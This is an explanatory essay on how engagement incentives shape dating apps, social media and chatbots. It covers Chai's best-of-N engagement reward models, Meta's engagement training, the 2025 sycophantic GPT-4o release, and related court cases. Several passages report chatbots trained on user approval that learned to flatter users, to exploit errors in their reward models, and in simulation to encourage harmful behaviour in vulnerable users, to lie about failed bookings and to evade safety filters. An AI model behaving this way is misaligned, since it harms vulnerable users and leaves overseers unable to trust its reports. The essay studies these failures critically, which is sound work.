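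When an app earns its money from advertising, showing someone twice as many ads in a round brings in less than twice the revenue. It is therefore more profitable to show a few ads per round over many rounds, as long as not too many people drop out in between.

In the model's harshest result, the company can profit from overconfident users, meaning less sought-after users (1s) who believe they are more sought-after (2s). They refuse other 1s and real 2s refuse them, so they keep paying until they drop out. To exploit them, the company has to lower its fee for 2s, which is worthwhile only if enough users are overconfident. If 5% of users drop out each round and equal numbers of each type join, about 6% of 1s must be overconfident.

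It is unclear how much of this carries over to a real app. Tastes in partners differ much more than the model allows, and a company can't mismatch users precisely unless it can rank them that way. The size of the loss depends on multiplying the partners' scores, which makes one couple of 2s and one couple of 1s better off in total than two mixed couples. Gieselmann notes that mixed couples could also reduce inequality between households. The model leaves out users recommending the app to friends or switching to a competitor.

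### Competition and reputation

In INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, marketing researchers Yue Wu and Paddy Padmanabhan describe a model they built with Kaifu Zhang. In the model, competing companies choose how good to make their matching technology and charge users by the month.

A monopolist has a weak incentive to improve its matching, and the incentive gets weaker the more it can charge, because it loses more revenue with each couple that leaves. Strong competition keeps margins low, so companies lose less when a couple leaves and have to offer better matching to attract anyone. Network effects, the benefits of having many other users, weaken the incentive. An app with excellent matching keeps losing users as they pair off, so companies hold back on technology when the size of the pool matters a lot. Patient customers also weaken the incentive, since people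 in no hurry to settle down will accept a cheaper and less effective service.

The result for monopolists seems to contradict Gieselmann's model, in which a company with enough pricing power matches people well. The difference is when the company gets paid. A company that has collected the full value of a relationship in advance gains nothing from delaying a match, whereas a higher monthly fee makes each month of delay more profitable. Wu and Padmanabhan therefore favour commissions or a large up-front fee. An up-front fee may solve only part of the problem. In a 2024 model by Antler, Bird and Fershtman, as summarised by Gieselmann, a matchmaker that charges a single up-front fee has reason to speed up the search but not to improve the quality of the matches.

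Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing companies of supplying bad technology on purpose, since a company that couldn't satisfy its customers would not survive long. This is the usual defence of the industry. The revenue table shows that it holds only if bad matching drives away enough people or loses the company enough recommendations.

Competition may not always stop dating apps from serving their users badly. Someone who has been on six bad dates can't easily tell a poor algorithm from bad luck. Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and many other apps, so a person who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still its customer. Leiken (2026), in *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, estimates the company's market share at roughly two-thirds. Gieselmann also cites research from 2024 in which users regarded even Tinder and its closest competitor, Bumble, as nearly independent products rather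 than substitutes.

However, *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) found from browsing and phone data that many people use several apps at once. These people can compare results. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", which suggests that its managers expect a reputation for successful matches to attract customers, though the slogan doesn't show that the app deserves that reputation.

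### What happened to marriage

If dating apps kept people from finding partners, fewer couples should marry where people use them more. Ershov and colleagues tested this across American counties, in what may be the broadest study of the question so far. They measured use with browsing records from 2002 to 2013, when people dated through desktop websites with long questionnaires, and phone records from 2017 to 2023, when people swiped through profiles on apps. They then compared use with each county's marriages, divorces and rates of sexually transmitted disease.

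Simply comparing app use and marriages across counties would mislead, because a county with many single people has both heavy app use and few weddings. The researchers therefore used changes in local app use caused by app use 20 to 100 kilometres away. A dating app becomes more useful when people in nearby counties join it, which draws in more local users. The method works if dating in those counties affects local marriages only through the apps. When the researchers replaced the nearby counties with randomly chosen ones, the effects disappeared, as expected.

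| Effect of 1% more dating sessions | Desktop sites | Mobile apps |
|---|---|---|
| Marriages | no clear effect | −0.40% |
| Divorces | +0.50% | −0.33% |
| Gonorrhoea rate | −0.44% | −0.84% |

The fall in marriages in the mobile era is consistent with apps holding back good matches, but also with the effects of swiping itself. Ershov and colleagues have a search model in which easier searching makes people choosier, even if no company manipulates the matches. When users can swipe to the next profile, they pass over people they would once have agreed to meet. The researchers also suspect that mobile profiles, which emphasise photos, give less information about whether two people will get on. They think fewer offline meetings could explain the lower disease rates as well as the fall in both marriages and divorces. Because these explanations don't depend on a profit motive, they could also apply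 to an app run by a charity.

Some of the results fit poorly with deliberate mismatching. Heavier use of apps aimed at LGBTQ+ people raised marriage rates in the mobile era, and younger users of desktop sites also married more. The companies behind those services had the same reason to keep customers searching. Access to a larger pool of partners may have outweighed any mismatching, or the companies may not have mismatched users at all.

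The estimates also need some caution. If the effect held for large changes, doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter, which is a lot to attribute to apps. The mobile period includes the pandemic, when local restrictions could have changed both app use and weddings across neighbouring counties. The phone data come from people who agreed to share them, often for payment. A fall in marriages isn't necessarily a loss, since some of the marriages that didn't happen may have been unwise. The researchers say their findings don't show whether people are better or worse off.

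Other evidence on the quality of matches is mixed. Gieselmann cites a 2010 study by Hitsch and colleagues that found online matches were close to efficient, though its data predate the large apps. Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall reported in 2024 that people who met their spouse online were less satisfied with their marriages. Neither result shows what a company intended.

### The accusations against Match Group

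On Valentine's Day 2024, a group of users accused Match Group in a proposed class action of acting on this incentive. They claimed that Tinder, Hinge and the company's other apps keep users in a loop by design (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). According to the complaint, Match Group secretly did all it could to "capture and sustain paying subscribers and keep them on-app" (quoted in *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive*). The alleged methods were mostly game-like features and notifications that play on the fear of missing a match. This accusation differs from Gieselmann's mismatching, since an app could have compulsive features and still recommend the best partners it can find.

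Match Group called the claims "preposterous" (Berg, 2024, *Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit*). It argued that countless people had deleted the apps after starting relationships through them (Top Class Actions). That is surely true, but it could also be true of a company that profits from matching people badly. In the revenue example, 38% of such a company's subscribers still leave with a partner, which amounts to a great many couples when there are millions of subscribers.

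The case never went to trial, so neither side's account was tested. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the claims belonged in arbitration because users had agreed to it when they signed up, and the case ended in December 2025 (MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025)). Juries have since ruled against social media companies over addictive design, but dating apps have faced no comparable verdict.

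Other cases against the company are not evidence of bad matching. Match Group agreed to a $14 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, over Match.com's six-month guarantee, its cancellation process and its handling of disputed card payments (Levine (2026), in *Match Group $14M FTC Settlement (Match.com)*). Making it hard to cancel is another, arguably cruder, way to keep users from leaving, but it doesn't change whom they meet.

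In a newer complaint, a single Match.com user alleges that the site attracts subscribers by promising their "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that these cost extra, according to Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says*. If the allegation is true, the company has a reason to keep its best recommendations out of the ordinary subscription, because subscribers wouldn't pay extra for matches they already get.

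Match Group's European business still describes its aims in the opposite terms. In November 2026, while challenging an €11 million data protection fine in Ireland's High Court, it said Tinder's primary purpose was to help people make "meaningful connections" and to encourage them to meet offline (The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026)). A company's description of its own purpose in a lawsuit is weak evidence, and so are its opponents' allegations.

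Leiken, who has worked on trust and safety policy at a large technology company, writes that people in product meetings across the industry keep discussing how to make an app "stickier". But she cites no document or test from a dating company. An internal record would be much stronger evidence if it showed that a dating company had improved its matching, seen subscriptions fall and gone back to the worse version. The closest example comes from recruitment. Wu and Padmanabhan recall a senior executive who complained that, because of his firm's matching technology, satisfied clients were leaving faster than the sales team could replace them. The firm then experimented with a less effective technology. Wu and Padmanabhan don't name the firm or report the result.

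## Training chatbots to keep users talking

Chatbot companies have been more open than dating companies. Several have described how they trained or selected chatbots for engagement and have reported results from live users.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early account by Chai Research of how it got people to talk to its chatbots for longer. Chai runs a companion app, where chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot in the paper was GPT-J, a tiny language model by today's standards. Chai had trained it on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. But the method is simple enough to follow in full, and Meta later experimented with the same signal.

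### Chai's reward model

A language model can answer the same message in many different ways. Chai took advantage of this:

1. Software labelled each past reply automatically. A reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least K more messages.
2. Engineers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted N replies.
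4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Engineers call the last two steps best-of-N selection. If y is the label, the whole method comes down to three lines:

y = 1 if the user sends at least K more messages, otherwise 0

reward of a reply = probability that y = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far

reply sent = whichever of the N drafts has the highest reward

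With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all. Chai got better results with K = 2. It usually drafted four replies.

Best-of-N selection can greatly change what users see without changing the chatbot. Suppose each draft has a 10% chance of flattering the user, and the reward model always ranks flattery first. Without selection, 10% of replies are flattering. With selection, the user sees a flattering reply whenever at least one draft flatters. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, with four drafts and 81% with 16.

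Small differences between replies also add up over a conversation. If the user answers each chatbot reply with the same probability c, they send 1/(1 − c) messages on average. Raising c from 95% to 97% increases that average from 20 messages to 33, although someone comparing single replies might see no difference.

That increase is about the same size as Chai's largest increase. Irvine and colleagues report that conversations were up to 70% longer with a reward model than without one. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, 30-day retention rose by more than 30%. The researchers attribute the higher retention to the longer conversations, but their month-long test of three labels suggests otherwise. One of the labels came from the app's "retry" button, which users press to get a different reply.

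| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention improved least with the label that lengthened conversations most. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which some content prolongs each session but makes people less likely to come back. It is unclear why the "retry" label did so much better, since all three reward models reduced retries by about 8%.

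Chai also invited users to give star ratings on 5% of replies. Reward models trained on those ratings lengthened conversations by only 1% to 10%. Most ratings carried little information, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. Data on user behaviour was far more plentiful. Each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. The method therefore favours companies that already have a lot of users.

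### Four replies to an angry user

Suppose a man tells the chatbot that his brother missed their mother's birthday, and that he is about to text his brother, "Don't bother coming at Christmas either." The chatbot drafts four replies. Their scores here are invented.

| Draft | Predicted chance that he keeps writing |
|---|---|
| "Leave it until tomorrow, then ring him." | 0.78 |
| "Your mum must have been hurt." | 0.88 |
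| "Do you know why he didn't come?" | 0.93 |
| "He's always been selfish. What else has he done?" | 0.95 |

The app sends the last draft. The first draft is probably the best advice, but it scores lowest because a man who follows it puts his phone down. If the app sent it and he stopped writing, Chai's software would label the reply a failure.

The third draft would be harmless, though, and scores almost as well. People tend to answer questions, and a reward model that had learned only this might choose either of the last two drafts. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine which kinds of reply their reward model favoured. Their results show that selecting for engagement works, but not that it made Chai's chatbots more corrosive.

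*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest were followed by more than twice as much further conversation as messages without it. It found a similar pattern when the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. A reward model trained to predict whether the user keeps writing could therefore give high scores to replies that express romantic interest. However, these are correlations among unusually heavy users, and someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot may write at length regardless of how it replies.

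### Training on hearts

Chai only filtered its chatbot's drafts. Reinforcement learning goes further and adjusts the chatbot itself, so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, but users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. The researchers combined this reward with two others, for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant in an A/B test.

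| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell in both trained versions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart as they end a chat. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so optimising for this form of engagement made the assistant worse at holding a conversation.

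The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. Han and colleagues tried to filter the worst examples out of the training data, but this had little effect, and they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

Meta's fullest account of training for engagement concerns the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the underlying model. The company tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. Each round went roughly like this:

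1. Meta collected conversations from users and testers and filtered them for privacy and safety.
2. Annotators, people hired to judge replies, saw two possible replies and chose the more engaging one.
3. Engineers trained a reward model on those choices.
4. They trained a new version of the chatbot, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.
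5. For seven days, they compared the new version with the current one in an A/B test.

The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the annotators' choices:

probability that annotators prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win the comparison 73% of the time. The reward model predicted annotators' choices only roughly. A late version matched their choices on 75% of pairs from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

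Meta measured success in two ways. Engagement breadth is the share of days in the test on which a user engaged, averaged over all users. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all:

breadth = average over users of (days active / days in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Suppose that in one week Ana chats every day and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on two days and sends 10, and Carl never opens the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0)/3, or 43%, and depth is 80/2, or 40 messages. If Ben stopped using the app, depth would rise to 70 while breadth fell to 33%. A company that tracked only depth could mistake the loss of its casual users for success.

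The most informative versions came after the launch. The table also gives their win rates, which are how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
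| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |

Version 12 looked like the best yet on users' conversations, but real users talked to it slightly less. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that exploited errors in the reward model. They decided to keep win rates below 65% and write that the later versions complied, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 percentage points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other three.

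Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight released versions improved both breadth and depth, but their full results show six, because version 8 slightly reduced breadth. Only four had statistically clear gains in both. Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with conversation. Version 10 succeeded mainly because it let characters send pictures unprompted. Still, if each version's first-week gain lasted, multiplying the eight depth results together gives a total rise of about three-quarters.

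The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, according to a language model that Meta used as a judge. The chatbots also became less preachy, broke users' instructions for their characters less often and refused fewer harmless requests. Users may well have welcomed all of this. But a chatbot that encourages users and one that never disagrees with them would both score well on positive sentiment, and the published measures don't include sycophancy, so it is hard to judge whether the replies became more sycophantic.

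They don't include users' wellbeing either, although Nie and colleagues list wellbeing among the purposes of the product. Nobody asked whether people who talked more to version 14 were less lonely, slept worse or saw less of their friends. The company's safety checks could block a dangerous reply, but they weren't designed to detect when someone was spending too much time talking to a fictional character.

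### Why Meta kept user signals at a distance

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, including whether they would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It decided against using these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for reasons that apply to Chai's method too:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks what they mean and give it to the final answer. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up would learn to give long answers instead of asking.
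- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, among flattering goodbyes. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different share of positive reactions from others. A reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
- A user who is already in a good mood may like whatever comes next.

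Better reward models don't remove every such bias. In one experiment, Meta's engineers hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might spread in the same way, although the engineers didn't test that.

Despite Meta's caution, annotators still chose the more engaging reply, not the one that would do the user most good. Meta also still used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or send another message to help select training examples for each new version. It judged every version by what users did in A/B tests, which exposed the flaws in version 12 because people used it less. A version that raised engagement by taking the user's side in every quarrel would have passed.

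### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on user ratings learns to exploit vulnerable people. They simulated the users because training it on real vulnerable people would be unethical. One language model played the chatbot, and others played users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated highest and fewer like those rated lowest. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training initially made it behave well in almost all the tests.

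| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Travel booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

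Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but this is less surprising because the researchers had written the simulated users to reward it. The advice setting is especially artificial because its users always enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers concede is unrealistic.

Their next experiment is more worrying because it doesn't depend on everyone rewarding bad advice. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would give good ratings for harmful encouragement. The background notes on these users contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot picked up on such cues and encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2%, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. According to Williams and colleagues, this also happened when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

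Average ratings would barely reveal such a problem. If 2% of users were gameable and encouraging a relapse raised their ratings by half a point, the overall average would rise by only 0.01. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal it. With the same share of gameable users, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when that data made up as much as three-quarters of the training set. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather, and the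 filter was less likely to catch these tactics.

Later work suggests that the results depend on details of the simulation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returned to the advice and politics settings with a mixture of gameable and other users. In a scenario about alcohol, for instance, some users wanted encouragement to drink and others were open to being talked out of it. Whether safety training reduced or increased the harm the chatbots did depended on how the researchers had designed the setting. A company therefore can't assume that a remedy that works in one simulation will work in its product.

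It is also uncertain how well simulated users stand in for real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which studied models competing for simulated audiences, cites a growing body of work suggesting that training with simulated users "holds substantial promise". *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. The researchers invited 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in much the same order overall, but they were poor at predicting each participant's preferences, chose different topics and were much more alike than real people. These differences matter for the 2% result, which depends on a few unusual users behaving realistically.

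The human half of the experiment gives some support to the milder worry that training on real people's ratings can push a chatbot towards flattery. Two of the four chatbots had received extra training on ratings that the same group of people had given two years earlier. Participants preferred these two to the original model and to one that was only given a description of the user. The extra training had also made the two chatbots more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues didn't find anything like the encouragement of drug use seen in the simulations, but their participants were paid volunteers talking for a few minutes, not people in a crisis.

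### Selection by A/B test alone

A company can favour flattery through A/B tests alone, without training on any user signal, as in the earlier example of the chatbot that took the user's side. Repeated often enough, this process resembles evolution. Updates introduce variation, because a change meant to fix one behaviour often alters others, and the company uses the tests to select which versions to keep.

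It also resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a reward of 1 or 0, and changes only if the reward is 1. The company does the same with whole versions of its product. Over many updates, it could end up with a chatbot that ends every answer by suggesting another question, hides its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor, or recommends a paid upgrade when another company offers the same feature free.

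One objection is that A/B testing has probably shaped chatbots much less than training has, because it selects only weakly. An A/B test produces one yes-or-no result per update, whereas Chai trained its reward models on as many as 24 million labelled replies. Tests are also noisy, so a company will often keep an update that made no difference.

That may be changing, because AI agents can now write the updates. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash and employs most of the researchers. The agents read recent conversations, looked for problems and rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that Ash receives before every conversation. Clinical experts reviewed each rewritten prompt. The company then tested the approved ones against the current prompt for about 48 hours and kept whichever had the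 best next-day retention. A run of the agents cost about $66 and took an hour.

After eight cycles, the measured gains in retention multiplied to 29.4%. This figure is too high, because the version that wins a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good. Zhu and colleagues corrected for luck by pulling each winner's result towards the average for all candidates, which was 1.02%:

adjusted gain = average gain + b × (measured gain − average gain)

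Here b is between 0 and 1, and is smaller for noisier tests. The last winner had a measured gain of 6.53% and a b of 0.27, so its adjusted gain was about 2.5%. Adjusting every winner this way gave a total of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles produced a clear improvement on their own, but weak, noisy tests can still add up to substantial selection in a few weeks.

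A second objection is that good behaviour also keeps users, and the Ash results support it. One of the two clear winners was a prompt called "Honest over agreeable". The final instructions tell Ash to let users decide how personal a conversation gets and to drop a subject when asked, as many people would want a human counsellor to do. In terms of the selection model described earlier, benefit may have varied more between these prompts than harmful pull did.

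In the fourth cycle, a prompt intended to make Ash's replies shorter raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7% to 13.8%. Its effect on retention was acceptable, but Slingshot AI rejected it under a rule that no version could win if it did worse on safety or sycophancy. Zhu and colleagues don't give the prompt's retention figure, so it is unclear whether it would have won without the rule. The case does show that an update meant to change one behaviour can also change another, and that a company can catch the side effect if it checks for it.

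Such checks work only for behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. Optimisation can get round them, at least in a simulation, as it did when the booking assistant switched from lying to discouragement. Next-day retention is also an odd goal for a mental-health service, because someone who has recovered has less reason to return, like a couple who met on a dating app. Zhu and colleagues accept that the outcomes they care about take too long to measure in a two-day test. They defend retention as a stand-in by citing research in which Ash's heavier users improved more on a depression questionnaire, but people who feel better may be more willing to keep up the conversations.

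It is also uncertain how much weight the largest companies give retention when they approve an update. OpenAI's A/B tests looked favourable before it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but that doesn't show that testing had made the model sycophantic.

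## Company records, testimony and court cases

Memos, test results and staff testimony are the best evidence of how much weight managers give to engagement, because they can show what a company measured, what its employees knew and what its managers chose.

Company records are much weaker evidence of how an app affects its users on average than of what the company knew. Suppose a company surveys teenagers who feel low, and a fifth of them blame its app. The survey proves that the company had heard the complaint, but without a comparison group it can't show that those teenagers would have felt better with a different app or with none.

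Outsiders see an unrepresentative sample of company records. An employee who leaks documents tends to copy the alarming ones, and lawyers pick the sentences most likely to sway a jury. If a company ran 200 studies of its product and ten found harm, a leak of those ten would show that it knew of ten problems but not what the other 190 studies found. Companies select in their own favour when they publish accounts of their mistakes or claim legal privilege over awkward files. A company that never studied its product's harms has no such research to leak, so the records that look worst may come from the companies that investigated harm most thoroughly.

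### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and news that people watched passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook also made the change because it was worried that people had been interacting less on the site, according to documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the documents in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

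Facebook measured the new goal in points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment or message earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, seven substantial comments from people quarrelling under a post earned 210 points, more than 200 likes would.

Within the year, Jonah Peretti, then head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. A team of data scientists took up the complaint and wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. One Polish party told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. That figure is the party's own estimate, and the party had an incentive to blame the algorithm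 rather than its own campaigning. But Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded.

The staff then proposed remedies, and in spring 2020 Facebook stopped giving extra weight to posts that its software predicted would travel through long chains of reshares, but only for political and health topics. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, suggested going further. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the company's abbreviation for its new goal). This is unusually direct evidence on whether incentives correct the problem, because it describes a chief executive making a change meant to reduce harmful content conditional on engagement, although it is only one employee's summary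 of one meeting.

Facebook's handling of the angry-face emoji suggests that reducing harmful content did not always reduce engagement. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* that from 2017 the ranking formula counted any emoji reaction as five likes. An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse, and in 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to four likes, then to one and a half, and in September 2020 to zero. By the company's own measurements, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

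Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. That is true, but the complaint in the memos was narrower and concerned what the formula promoted. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, gave a better defence, saying that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company therefore employed a team to find and limit the damage. The memos came out of that team's work. They can't show whether the change made users more hostile to their political opponents. Testing that requires survey data, such as those of Germano and colleagues, and randomised experiments.

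### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is unusually well documented for a decision inside a chatbot company. OpenAI published two explanations, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

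OpenAI began tracking use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, according to their article, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

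That month, engineers built many candidate updates and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One candidate, which staff called HH, stood out. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried it, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway, on 24 and 25 April. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

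The newspaper's account and the company's fuller one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), differ in emphasis and in some details.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users "liked" the model | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Staff concern | Some testers found it "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The tone team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
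| Reason for release | Good test scores and positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the tone team's doubts |
| Cause of the flattery | Several changes combined, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | One with "more balanced responses" | GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic |

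Both accounts agree on the central point, that managers knew some expert testers were uneasy but trusted the numbers instead. OpenAI describes this as "the wrong call". A company has little reason to falsely admit a mistake, so this admission is stronger evidence than the rest of OpenAI's statement.

The importance of return rates is less certain. OpenAI's statement lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but only the newspaper, citing four employees, reports that HH brought people back more often. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, confirmed that the company watches whether users return, because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People do return to products that are useful, but they may also return to one that flatters them, and the return rate doesn't show which reason applies.

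The flattery seems to have come from training on approval. The thumbs-up data weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The A/B test later gave managers a reason to overrule the people who had noticed the problem. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that might have supported them, although a competitor, Anthropic, had developed one in 2022, according to the newspaper.

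People in the test liked a model that many others mocked within hours. An A/B test averages over everyone, whereas the complaints came from the most vocal users. People may also enjoy a single compliment and tire of it only when they see that everyone else's business plan gets the same praise.

OpenAI reversed the update within days, which suggests that companies will sometimes give up engagement. It also promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, released that August, flattered users less. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This target doesn't prove that OpenAI planned to bring the flattery back, but it creates the same temptation that HH had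 exposed.

### Two verdicts against Meta

Under Section 230, a 1996 law, American courts generally can't hold websites responsible for what their users post. Lawyers have recently avoided this restriction by suing over the design of apps, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

The first such case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman from California, known in court as Kaley, who started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at 11. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). It held Meta liable for 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, for the rest. Snapchat and TikTok had settled before the trial.

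Her lawyers showed the jury two Meta documents. According to one, to succeed with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to the other, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13. Together the documents are good evidence that Meta measured retention among children and wanted more of them as users, but they are not evidence of what caused this woman's depression.

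Zuckerberg testified that people would have no reason to keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. This is the strongest general defence a company has, but the models described earlier show how people can keep using an app that wastes some of their time or that they would enjoy more without its harmful content. Continued use shows that using an app is better for people than not using it at all, at least if they foresee its effects, which an 11-year-old is unlikely to do.

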